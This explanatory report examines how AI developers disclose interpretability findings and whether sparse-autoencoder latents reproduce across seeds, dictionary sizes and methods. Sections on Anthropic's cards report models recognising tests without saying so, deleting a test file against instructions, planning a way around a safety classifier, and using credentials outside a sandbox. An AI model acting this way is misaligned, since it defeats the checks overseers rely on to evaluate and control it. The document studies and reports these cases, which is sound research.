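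Anthropic believes that the latent represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. Weak activation makes the action salient, while strong activation triggers a refusal. As evidence, it reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the latent all represent unpleasant, high-arousal emotions. The top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", have a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the latent.

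The cosine of 0.13 between the latent and the emotion vector is unlikely to be chance, since two random directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in magnitude. However, activations are not spread evenly, so unrelated directions in a real model can overlap more than random ones. The overlap is also small: the angle between the two is about 83 degrees, and less than 2% of the latent's squared length lies along the emotion vector. This is consistent with the explanation but far too little to establish it.

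Readers can check a fair amount of this from the card. It includes transcript excerpts that show what the model did, and the texts that activate the latent most strongly, so readers can judge whether the label fits. It also gives 95% confidence intervals for the steering results. But the strongest examples reveal little about the texts that activate the latent weakly. Readers also can't tell whether a neighbouring latent or a random direction would have produced the same curve. Anthropic used random directions as a control in a different experiment, but describes no such control for this one.

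The card's text does not include the latent's number, the dictionary size or the random seed. An auditor with access to the model and the dictionary would still have to ask for the latent's number.

The auditor would also need the right version of the model. Anthropic ran these analyses on several early versions and cautions that they may not represent the final one. It also found that the effects of individual latents often changed during later training, so a label or steering result from one version may not hold for the version that customers use. Outside testing has a similar problem. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of a later Anthropic model, and that version was stronger at AI research than the released one.

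The steering result also matters for regulation based on activation levels. A rule that treated high activation of the "unsafe and risky code" feature as a warning sign could penalise a model for the internal activity that makes it refuse.

### Counting what the model does not write

Anthropic also measured how often Mythos Preview thought it was being tested, whether or not it said so. The researchers applied the verbalizer just before each of the model's replies and graded the resulting text for signs of this belief.

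The reported rate of test awareness depends heavily on the unit of counting. In simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of a test, mostly unstated, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Some unstated awareness appeared in 28.7% of separate conversations and in a majority of full investigations, which can include several conversations. Anthropic suggests that closing "debrief" conversations, which discuss evaluation more openly, may explain part of the last figure. Larger units also contain more turns, which would explain much of the increase. If each turn independently had a 7.6% chance of showing awareness, about a third of five-turn conversations would contain at least one turn that did. A developer could accurately report any of these figures, but they would give readers very different impressions.

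The rate was far lower in ordinary coding sessions, at seven out of about 2,700 turns. The comparison is useful because it uses the same tool and unit in both settings.

Anthropic built a second detector from a direction that separates prompts framed as tests from similar prompts without that framing, but found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer. The card gives four examples that both tools flagged, which makes them individually more convincing but less typical.

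In another episode, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify any. The verbalizer produced text about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no latent for awareness of a grader. They trusted the verbalizer and suggested that their dictionary might be too small to have learned one. If they are right, searching only that dictionary would have missed the model's awareness.

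Anthropic describes its settings most fully for an experiment on three directions related to being tested or watched. The researchers suppressed each direction at every layer, at a tenth of the typical activation length, which was about the most they could use before the model's output deteriorated. For comparison, they suppressed directions built from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving. Suppressing the test-related directions moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Mythos Preview, but they know enough to attempt a similar one on another model.

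### From the analysis to the summary

Summaries tend to leave out the qualifications attached to findings. In one Mythos Preview episode, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Latents related to evasion and secrecy fired, while the verbalizer's text described the workaround as legitimate. In its detailed analysis, Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked getting around a check and did not show that the model thought this was wrong. In a shorter passage elsewhere in the card, Anthropic treats the latents active in this and similar episodes as a sign that the model was aware its actions were deceptive.

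In the summary of its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that "interpretability analyses" indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. That sentence doesn't mention a latent, direction or verbalizer, so someone who reads only the summary won't know what kind of evidence supports the conclusion.

Test results lose much less when shortened this way. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Readers can compare these figures across models without knowing how the models work inside. The article also lists interpretability research among Anthropic's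 sources of evidence, but gives no internal measurement that readers could compare in the same way.

A reader may also have to go through several documents to trace a claim about risk back to its evidence. In its summary, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low, and refers to the company's August risk report for the reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases part of its case on the company's alignment assessment, the heading under which the June summary lists its interpretability findings. The report also has a section on the scope of redactions. The developer decides how much detail to pass on at each step.

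### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a category called Verbalized Metagaming, which covers cases where the model reasons in its chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers) about how it will be graded or rewarded. These cases can be counted without access to activations, and two people with the same transcripts could compare their counts passage by passage. This method misses anything the model does not write down, and in Anthropic's audits most of the awareness of being tested was unwritten.

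OpenAI renamed that section and revised its content six days after publishing the card, and recorded the change in a public log. It also expanded its account of the limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. A dated log would be just as useful for latents, whose labels can change while the underlying numbers stay the same.

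Google DeepMind summarises its safety evaluations in model cards and publishes the full results in separate reports. Its *Model cards* page describes the cards as simple, structured overviews, and lists one for Gemini 4 Argon that was updated on 13 October 2026. According to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the cards are meant to give essential information, including known limitations, mitigations and safety performance. Under this description, a card may include a finding about activations but doesn't have to, so the absence of one would not mean that Google had never looked.

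### Latents that anyone can look up

Google DeepMind has also released Gemma Scope, the set of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models that Leask and colleagues used. Anyone can download both the models and the dictionaries. Neuronpedia, a public website, has a page for each latent, identified by model, layer, dictionary and number. The page shows the texts that activate the latent most and usually an automatically generated description.

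If a researcher claims that a numbered latent responds to insecure code, a sceptic can test the claim without the researcher's cooperation. The sceptic can load the same dictionary, run it on a random sample of programs and see which ones activate the latent. They can also steer the model with that latent.

These checks cover only the Gemma 2 models, not Google's Gemini models. The table compares the public latents with the units in the Mythos Preview card.

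| Unit | How researchers obtain and name it | Where in the model | Intervention reported | Can an outsider find it again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, Mythos Preview | SAE; contrasting texts or inspection of transcripts | One layer, about two thirds through | Yes, for some | No |
| Emotion or persona vector, Mythos Preview | Activations on stories or on text in different personas; named after the emotion or persona | Residual stream | Yes | No, but the recipe can be tried on other models |
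| Test-awareness directions, Mythos Preview | Difference between matched prompts; named after the contrast | All layers | Yes, with strength and controls | No, but the recipe can be tried on other models |
| Verbalizer text, Mythos Preview | A trained model writes a summary | Activations at one token | Not for awareness of a grader | No |
| Latent, Gemma Scope | SAE; usually an automatic description | Layer given in the latent's address | Anyone can run one | Yes |

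The most detailed public evidence about a frontier model's internals comes from a developer that chose the model version, the concepts, the examples and the level of detail. The account is good evidence of what the developer's researchers do, and it is more credible because they report disagreements between their own tools. It is much weaker evidence about the model itself, because outsiders cannot rerun the analysis without access to the weights.

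## Training the same method again with another seed or size

When an auditor trains a new dictionary to look for a reported latent, whether they find it depends partly on chance. An SAE starts training with random weights, which are determined by a number called the random seed. Repeating a run with the same seed, data and settings should give practically the same dictionary, so it tests little more than the developer's record-keeping. To find out whether a latent depends on the model or on the starting weights, researchers change the seed and keep everything else fixed. They can also change the dictionary size.

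### Two runs on the same model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, changing only the seed. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Latents are numbered arbitrarily, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They matched once by decoder directions and once by encoder weights, which determine when a latent activates. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

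By this rule, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was about 30%. An auditor who retrained such a dictionary would miss most of the original latents, even if the developer had reported them all honestly. This is direct evidence against uniqueness, the first of the three properties of a canonical unit.

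Comparing an SAE with more runs matched more of its latents, but only slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M and found that about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight. So some latents must be much more likely to reappear than others.

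Some of the latents without a counterpart, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict where the latent was active, but the latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with its partner in the other dictionary. Failing to find a latent like this in another dictionary would not show that the developer had mislabelled it.

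The overlap between seeds also depends on the type of SAE. The older design penalises the sum of the latent activations (an L1 penalty). The newer TopK design instead keeps the *k* largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the L1 penalty than with TopK, even when similar numbers of latents were active. Overlap also fell as the dictionary or *k* grew, and rose with longer training.

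This helps explain why earlier results looked better. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that standard SAEs with an L1 penalty learned similar latents on GPT-2 whatever the seed. SAEs trained to preserve the model's final output, instead of the activations at one layer, differed greatly between seeds unless they were also trained to preserve activations in later layers. Many different dictionaries can apparently support the same behaviour, so preserving the output is not enough to single one out.

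Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started all the public dictionaries in Gemma Scope from the same seed. Comparing these dictionaries cannot show whether a latent reappears with another seed. A researcher would have to train new ones to find out.

### How often a latent comes back

A comparison of two runs gives each latent a yes or a no. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated a probability instead. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, chose one as the anchor, and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each of its latents:

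$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(\mathbf{e}_i^{(0)},\mathbf{e}_j^{(k)}\right)\ge 0.7\right\}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of latent *i* in the anchor, $\mathbf{e}_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of latent *j* in dictionary *k*, and *N* is 95. The expression in braces contributes 1 if the closest latent in dictionary *k* has a cosine of at least 0.7, and 0 otherwise. A latent with a match in 57 of the other dictionaries has a reappearance probability of 57/95, or 0.6.

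The average was about 0.75, but it describes few latents well. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

An average of 0.75 also means that two random runs would share about 75% of their latents, far more than the 42% Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia 160M. Much of this gap probably comes from differences in method. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match and studied a different part of the model. On Pythia 160M with 32,768 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 53% to 57% of latents were stable across nearly all runs, depending on the layer.

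The share of unstable latents varied widely between settings. In Gemma 2 2B, it was at most about 4% in every layer tested. In one layer of Pythia 160M, doubling the dictionary from 32,768 to 65,536 latents raised it from 10% to 47%, but the same change lowered it in another layer.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much the unstable latents matter by leaving latents out of the sum that reconstructs the activations. Stable latents activate more often, on 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%, so the researchers left out four times as many unstable latents to remove a similar amount of activity. Leaving out unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction, while leaving out stable ones made it much worse. The pattern was the same when they put the reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

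The automatic descriptions differed too. Typical unstable latents responded to spelling, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones typically responded to phrases such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. For GPT-2, at least, an auditor would lose little of general importance by ignoring unstable latents. But the masking test averages over ordinary web text, so a latent for a rare and dangerous subject would hardly affect the result, even if it mattered a great deal when that subject came up.

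Few auditors have the resources to train 96 dictionaries. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds for each value of *k*, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. The share of stable latents was 64% at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and 3.4% at *k* = 256. Most latents at *k* = 256 were rarely or never active, but even among the active ones, only about 16% were stable. Changing *k* alone can therefore determine whether most of a dictionary's latents reappear in other runs.

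Lim and colleagues used six measurements of a latent, all taken from one dictionary, to predict whether it was stable. Their method ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best single measurement was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents reappeared more reliably than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A predictor fitted to Pythia-70M also worked on a model with twice as many dimensions per layer, and somewhat less well on GPT-2.

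If this holds for frontier models, a developer could report each latent with an estimated chance that it would reappear, without training another dictionary. The 87% is somewhat inflated, however, because Lim and colleagues left out latents that matched in only one of the two other runs, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

In their main experiments, all three teams also used the same data in the same order for every run. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes latents easier to match. An auditor who used a different sample of text would face a harder test than any of these figures reflect.

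### Different directions, same space

A latent that does not reappear in a second run may be an accident of the first, or the second run may have represented the same part of activation space with a different set of directions.

Suppose the first run learns three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and the second learns the three directions in the rows of this table. The second run's directions each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each entry is the cosine between one of these directions and an axis.

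| Second run | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

No cosine exceeds 0.67, so at a cut-off of 0.7 the two runs have nothing in common. Yet both sets span exactly the same space. For example, one can rebuild the first axis from the second run's directions, here called **u**₁, **u**₂ and **u**₃ from top to bottom:

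$$(1,0,0)=\tfrac{2}{3}\mathbf{u}_1+\tfrac{2}{3}\mathbf{u}_2-\tfrac{1}{3}\mathbf{u}_3$$

If these three dimensions were part of a larger layer, an auditor comparing projection matrices would report perfect agreement, while one comparing latents would report none.

For some kinds of data, one of the two sets is a better dictionary than the other. SAE activations cannot be negative, so an SAE could not use the −1/3 in the formula. If the model's activations usually lay along one axis at a time, training would favour the axes, because they need only one active latent. The choice of directions becomes arbitrary when different sets give nearly the same training loss on the data.

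Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where individual unstable latents changed with the seed but the region they occupied stayed much the same. In samples of equal size, the unstable latents spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. The main directions of the unstable group in one run described the unstable groups in other runs almost as well as those groups' own main directions did.

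That region is large, though. A random 450-dimensional subspace would contain about 59% of the squared length of a random vector in this layer, so considerable overlap would occur by chance. The result is much less precise than the three-direction example, where the shared space is small and the agreement is exact.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this mechanism could produce instability by itself, using artificial data built from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the directions were unrelated to one another, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding many directions into a small subspace is therefore enough to make latents unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues say this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises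 the same way.

Some representations are hard to describe with separate directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues developed a test for features that do not break down into independent one-dimensional parts. They found circular representations of days of the week in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and of months in Mistral 7B. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to calculate, for example, which day comes a given number of days after another.

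An SAE has to cover such a circle with straight directions, and it can do so in many ways. If one run places three latents 120 degrees apart and another run's three are rotated by 60 degrees, each latent is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other run. That is a cosine of 0.5, so none match. If each run has seven evenly spaced latents, every latent is within 26 degrees of one in the other run, so it has a match with a cosine of at least 0.9. This is true even if one run's latent points at Tuesday and its match points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

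Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, generalise this to curved shapes of any kind, called manifolds. In their theory, an SAE can capture a manifold globally, with a small group of latents whose combinations contain the whole shape, or locally, with many latents that each cover one patch. Either way, the shape is rarely visible in any single latent, so they recommend searching for groups of latents that belong together. The group would then be the unit to name in a disclosure, and its projection matrix would be easier to find again than its individual latents.

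### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Changing the dictionary size tests uniqueness and the other two properties of a canonical unit. Researchers knew before the seed experiments that a latent in a small dictionary is often replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which they call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues recount how a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, split into three latents that responded to letters, digits and encoded text respectively.

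If larger SAEs only split the latents of smaller ones, they would represent the same information in more detail, and a developer's choice of size would matter little. Leask and colleagues tested this by stitching, or adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If adding a latent reduced the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, they called it novel, because it contained information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rose, the latent duplicated information the smaller SAE already contained. They called this a reconstruction latent, because it could replace similar latents in the smaller SAE.

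Trying every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity to sort the latents. Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, which had 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's.

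Leask and colleagues moved step by step from the dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding novel latents and swapping reconstruction latents, and the error fell on average at each step. The novel latents are evidence that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. The largest dictionary may well be incomplete too, because the error was still falling at 98,304 latents. So when a developer fails to find a latent, as Anthropic failed to find one for awareness of a grader, the reason may only be that its dictionary was too small.

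Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as expected if larger dictionaries learn combinations like the one in the "blue square" example. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 latents in the original dictionary.

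Besides science, fame and Germany, the parts of the "Einstein" latent included astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. "Rugby" divided into sport, Ireland and words beginning with R, among others. Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the right latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

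These results are evidence against atomicity, though weaker evidence than the stitching results provide against completeness. Any direction can be written as a sum of others, so the argument depends on the parts being few and meaningful. In most of the examples they are, although it is hard to see why "Android" should contain a part for Californian cities. The meta-SAE also explains only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the named parts leave much of a typical latent unexplained.

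The meta-SAE's latents closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, which supports the view that large dictionaries combine what smaller ones keep separate. The small dictionaries still aren't canonical, because they are incomplete. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries.

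### What the matching threshold decides

Every percentage so far depends on the rule for counting two latents as the same. In the three-direction example, lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the number of matched directions from zero to all three. But each direction then has two equally good matches, so the auditor still couldn't tell which latent had reappeared.

The cut-off also affects which latents count as new in a larger dictionary. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles, a latent halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each, which just counts as a match at a cut-off of 0.7. A latent for "large blue square" has a cosine of 0.58 with each of its three parts, so it would count as new even though it adds no information. Leask and colleagues chose their cut-offs by looking at how latents affected the reconstruction error, so the values aren't purely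 conventional, but they differed between models.

Reporting an average avoids the need for a cut-off. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose pairing the latents of two dictionaries one to one and averaging the absolute values of their cosines. This measure gives the three-direction example a score of 0.67 instead of zero. But an average doesn't show how the cosines are distributed, as these invented cases illustrate.

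| Cosines between paired latents | Average | Share that match at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 80% at 1, 20% at 0 | 0.80 | 80% |
| Half at 0.95, half at 0.65 | 0.80 | 50% |

Real dictionaries are less sensitive to the rule than these examples. Paulo and Belrose found that cosines cluster at high and low values. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the cut-off, the percentages changed but the ranking of SAE types did not. They also found that allowing several latents to share a partner, instead of using the Hungarian algorithm, made almost no difference to which latents matched.

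Lim and colleagues checked whether latents that match at 0.7 behave alike by comparing the activations of each stable latent with those of its match on the same text. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. A match at this cut-off is therefore good evidence that both runs learned the same latent, at least in small models. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that the second run didn't learn it, because that run may have covered the same space in another way.

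### Making dictionaries more stable

The simplest remedy is to choose a different type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a similar number active at once. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
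|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

HierarchicalTopK has to reconstruct well at several values of *k* at once, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. In this comparison, the types that reappear more reliably capture less of the activations. A developer that wanted a reproducible list could choose the L1 penalty, but the list would leave more out. With TopK, longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

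Pooling latents from several runs avoids most of this trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the pool, selected the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often and briefly trained the dictionary they formed. It captured almost as much of the activations as a standard one, and its average score for automatic descriptions rose from 0.818 to 0.850. Its scores on two other tests fell, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090. A modest number of source dictionaries was enough to make stable latents dominate, but training several dictionaries still multiplies the compute needed. Pooling also discards latents that appeared in only one run, even those with a clear meaning, such as the one for Supreme Court citations.

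Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the size of the SAE's own weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of active latents shared by all three seeds, by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty left about 90% of the latents permanently inactive. In the dictionary they examined most closely, 1,699 out of 16,384 stayed active. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller gain than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a better dictionary size, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size for comparison.

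They also report that steering with a latent produced the expected effect in 13.0% of trials for the regularised SAE, up from 6.3% for the ordinary one. But they steered only with latents that had a usable description, which included all 300 sampled from the ordinary SAE and only 185 of the 300 from the regularised one. If the other 115 counted as failures, the regularised SAE's success rate would be 8.0%.

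Jedryszek and Crook's baseline is also surprisingly low. In their ordinary dictionaries, fewer than 10% of latents matched even by decoder direction alone, while Lim and colleagues found 64% stable on the same layer of the same model. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionary was twice as large, and the length of training may also have differed. In Lim and colleagues' runs, the stable share of the latents they could classify rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion, so a stability figure means little without the training details.

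Another approach ties the dictionary to the data. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that TopK SAEs on the image model DINOv2 had an average cosine of only about 0.5 between seeds. In one comparison, the second most important latent for recognising rabbits had a cosine of only 0.58 with its closest counterpart in the other run. To fix this, they required every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights, which limits where training can place a latent. This made the dictionaries about as stable as those from older, simpler methods, and a slightly looser version reconstructed the activations as well as ordinary SAEs. So far the method has worked on images, but Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions with it on text.

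Song and colleagues disagree with the pessimistic reading of these experiments. They argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a goal and measure it routinely, and they report an average cosine of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. They also argue mathematically that every run must find the same directions, apart from their order and scale, if no two combinations of at most *k* latents give the same activation vector and the SAE reconstructs enough varied data perfectly. In a test with 16 artificial features, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs.

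The guarantee is hard to apply to a real model. The SAEs in that test had the right dictionary size and value of *k*, which nobody knows for a language model. The theorem gives a number of examples that is enough, which is about 940,000 for the 16 features but has more than 300 digits for the GPT-2 dictionaries above. The condition on combinations also fails where several latents lie in one plane, because two different pairs of them can add up to the same vector. This can happen in weekday circles and in the crowded subspaces of Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data. TopK also does better than the L1 design in Song and colleagues' artificial test, but worse in the language model experiments of Paulo and Belrose and of Gerasimov and colleagues.

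Song and colleagues also argue that when a developer trains a dictionary on private data and publishes only the descriptions, outsiders cannot inspect the data, so reappearance across runs is one of the few signs that a latent is more than an accident of training. To give outsiders this evidence, a developer would have to report how often each named latent reappeared, because a dictionary with an average of 0.80 can still contain latents that no other run would find.

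## Different methods applied to the same model

Changing the seed shows whether one method gives consistent results. A regulator comparing reports from several developers has a harder task, because one developer may list neurons, another latents and another parameter components. Researchers have begun to compare these methods on the same model. Two methods can produce lists with matching entries, or they can give the same account of what the model does but divide it into different units.

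In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) describe a case where two methods show one kind of agreement but not the other. They studied how Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, translates the Russian word for "red". In layer 22 they found three active neurons, all polysemantic. The transcoder for the same layer had latents that responded only to red, each mixing two to four neurons. Both methods find the colour in the same layer, but a report based on neurons would list three units, none of which could accurately be labelled "red".

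### Transcoder latents that match neurons

Researchers adopted transcoders largely because neurons seemed too polysemantic to work with. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked how much transcoder latents differ from the neurons they were supposed to replace. They call a latent a neuron feature if it closely matches a single neuron in both the input that activates it and what it adds to the output.

The output side is simple, because each neuron has one column of weights that works like a latent's decoder direction. The input side takes more work. Recent models use a gated MLP, in which two weighted sums of the input **x** feed each neuron. If **p** and **q** are the two lists of weights, the neuron's activation is

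$$a = \sigma(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

When the first sum, **p**·**x**, is large and positive, σ hardly changes it, so the activation is roughly the product of the two sums. The direction in which the input raises this product fastest is then

$$(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{p} + (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{q}$$

If the two sums are similar in size, this points along **q** + **p** when the second sum is positive and **q** − **p** when it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units by this count. The number of units therefore depends on a counting convention, even though the architecture fixes the neurons.

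A latent is a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine above a cut-off with those of the same neuron. The cut-off is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the measurement. In most transcoders, it separates two distinct groups of latents, a tight cluster whose encoder and decoder directions are both close to a neuron's, and a large remainder. But a latent that mixes two neurons equally, like the one halfway between "blue" and "square", can just pass the 0.7 cut-off without being a copy of either.

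Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Neuron features are a minority of the latents in every transcoder, but on average they activate more than ten times as often as the other latents. The table gives the share of neuron features in six of the transcoders at a cut-off of 0.7.

| Model | Share of latents, second half of layers | Share of activity, first half | Share of activity, second half |
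|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.2% | 10% | 25% |

The share of activity in the second half of the layers ranges from 14% to 59% across the 13 models and exceeds half in seven of them. The share is higher when measured two thirds of the way through the model with a cut-off of 0.6, rising from 58% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 83% in the largest. The paper's headline figure of over half of late-layer activity is fair for many of these models, but it depends on the layer and the cut-off.

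Features whose directions match a neuron's mostly behave like that neuron. A neuron's activation predicts when its neuron feature fires, with a median score of at least 0.977, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, however, neuron features fire about a third as often as their neurons. They fire on only some of the texts that activate the neuron, so a label that fits the feature may not fit the neuron's other activations.

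Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the real MLP. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. In the same layer, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other latents together reached about 0.05. The other latents help reconstruct the layer's output but apparently don't compute it the way the layer does. The researchers did not test how the transcoder and the MLP respond to larger interventions.

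### Which latents come back

If neuron features reflect something in the model, they should also recur across seeds more often than other latents do. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders with different seeds on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and counted a latent as recurring if both its directions had a match above 0.7 in the other run. The last column below is the number of recurring latents that are not neuron features.

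| Dictionary size | Recurring | Neuron features | Both | Recurring, but not neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

Around 90% of neuron features recur at every dictionary size. In the smallest dictionary, they make up 78% of all recurring latents. Results are similar for an SAE trained on the same MLP's output, where 83% of neuron features recur but only 1.2% of other latents do.

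Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that most of what transcoders learn reliably is neuron features. They point out that the million-latent dictionary yields about as many recurring latents (22,000) as the layer has signed neurons (20,480). But half of those recurring latents match no neuron, so the similar totals are weak evidence for the conclusion. The number of recurring latents that match no neuron also grows fivefold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, which accounts for most of the growth in recurring latents.

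The strongest evidence against the paper's claim that only neuron features recur is in its appendix. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 latents, 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four fifths of the recurring latents matched no neuron. The paper does not explain these latents. Most of the 13 public transcoders use JumpReLU.

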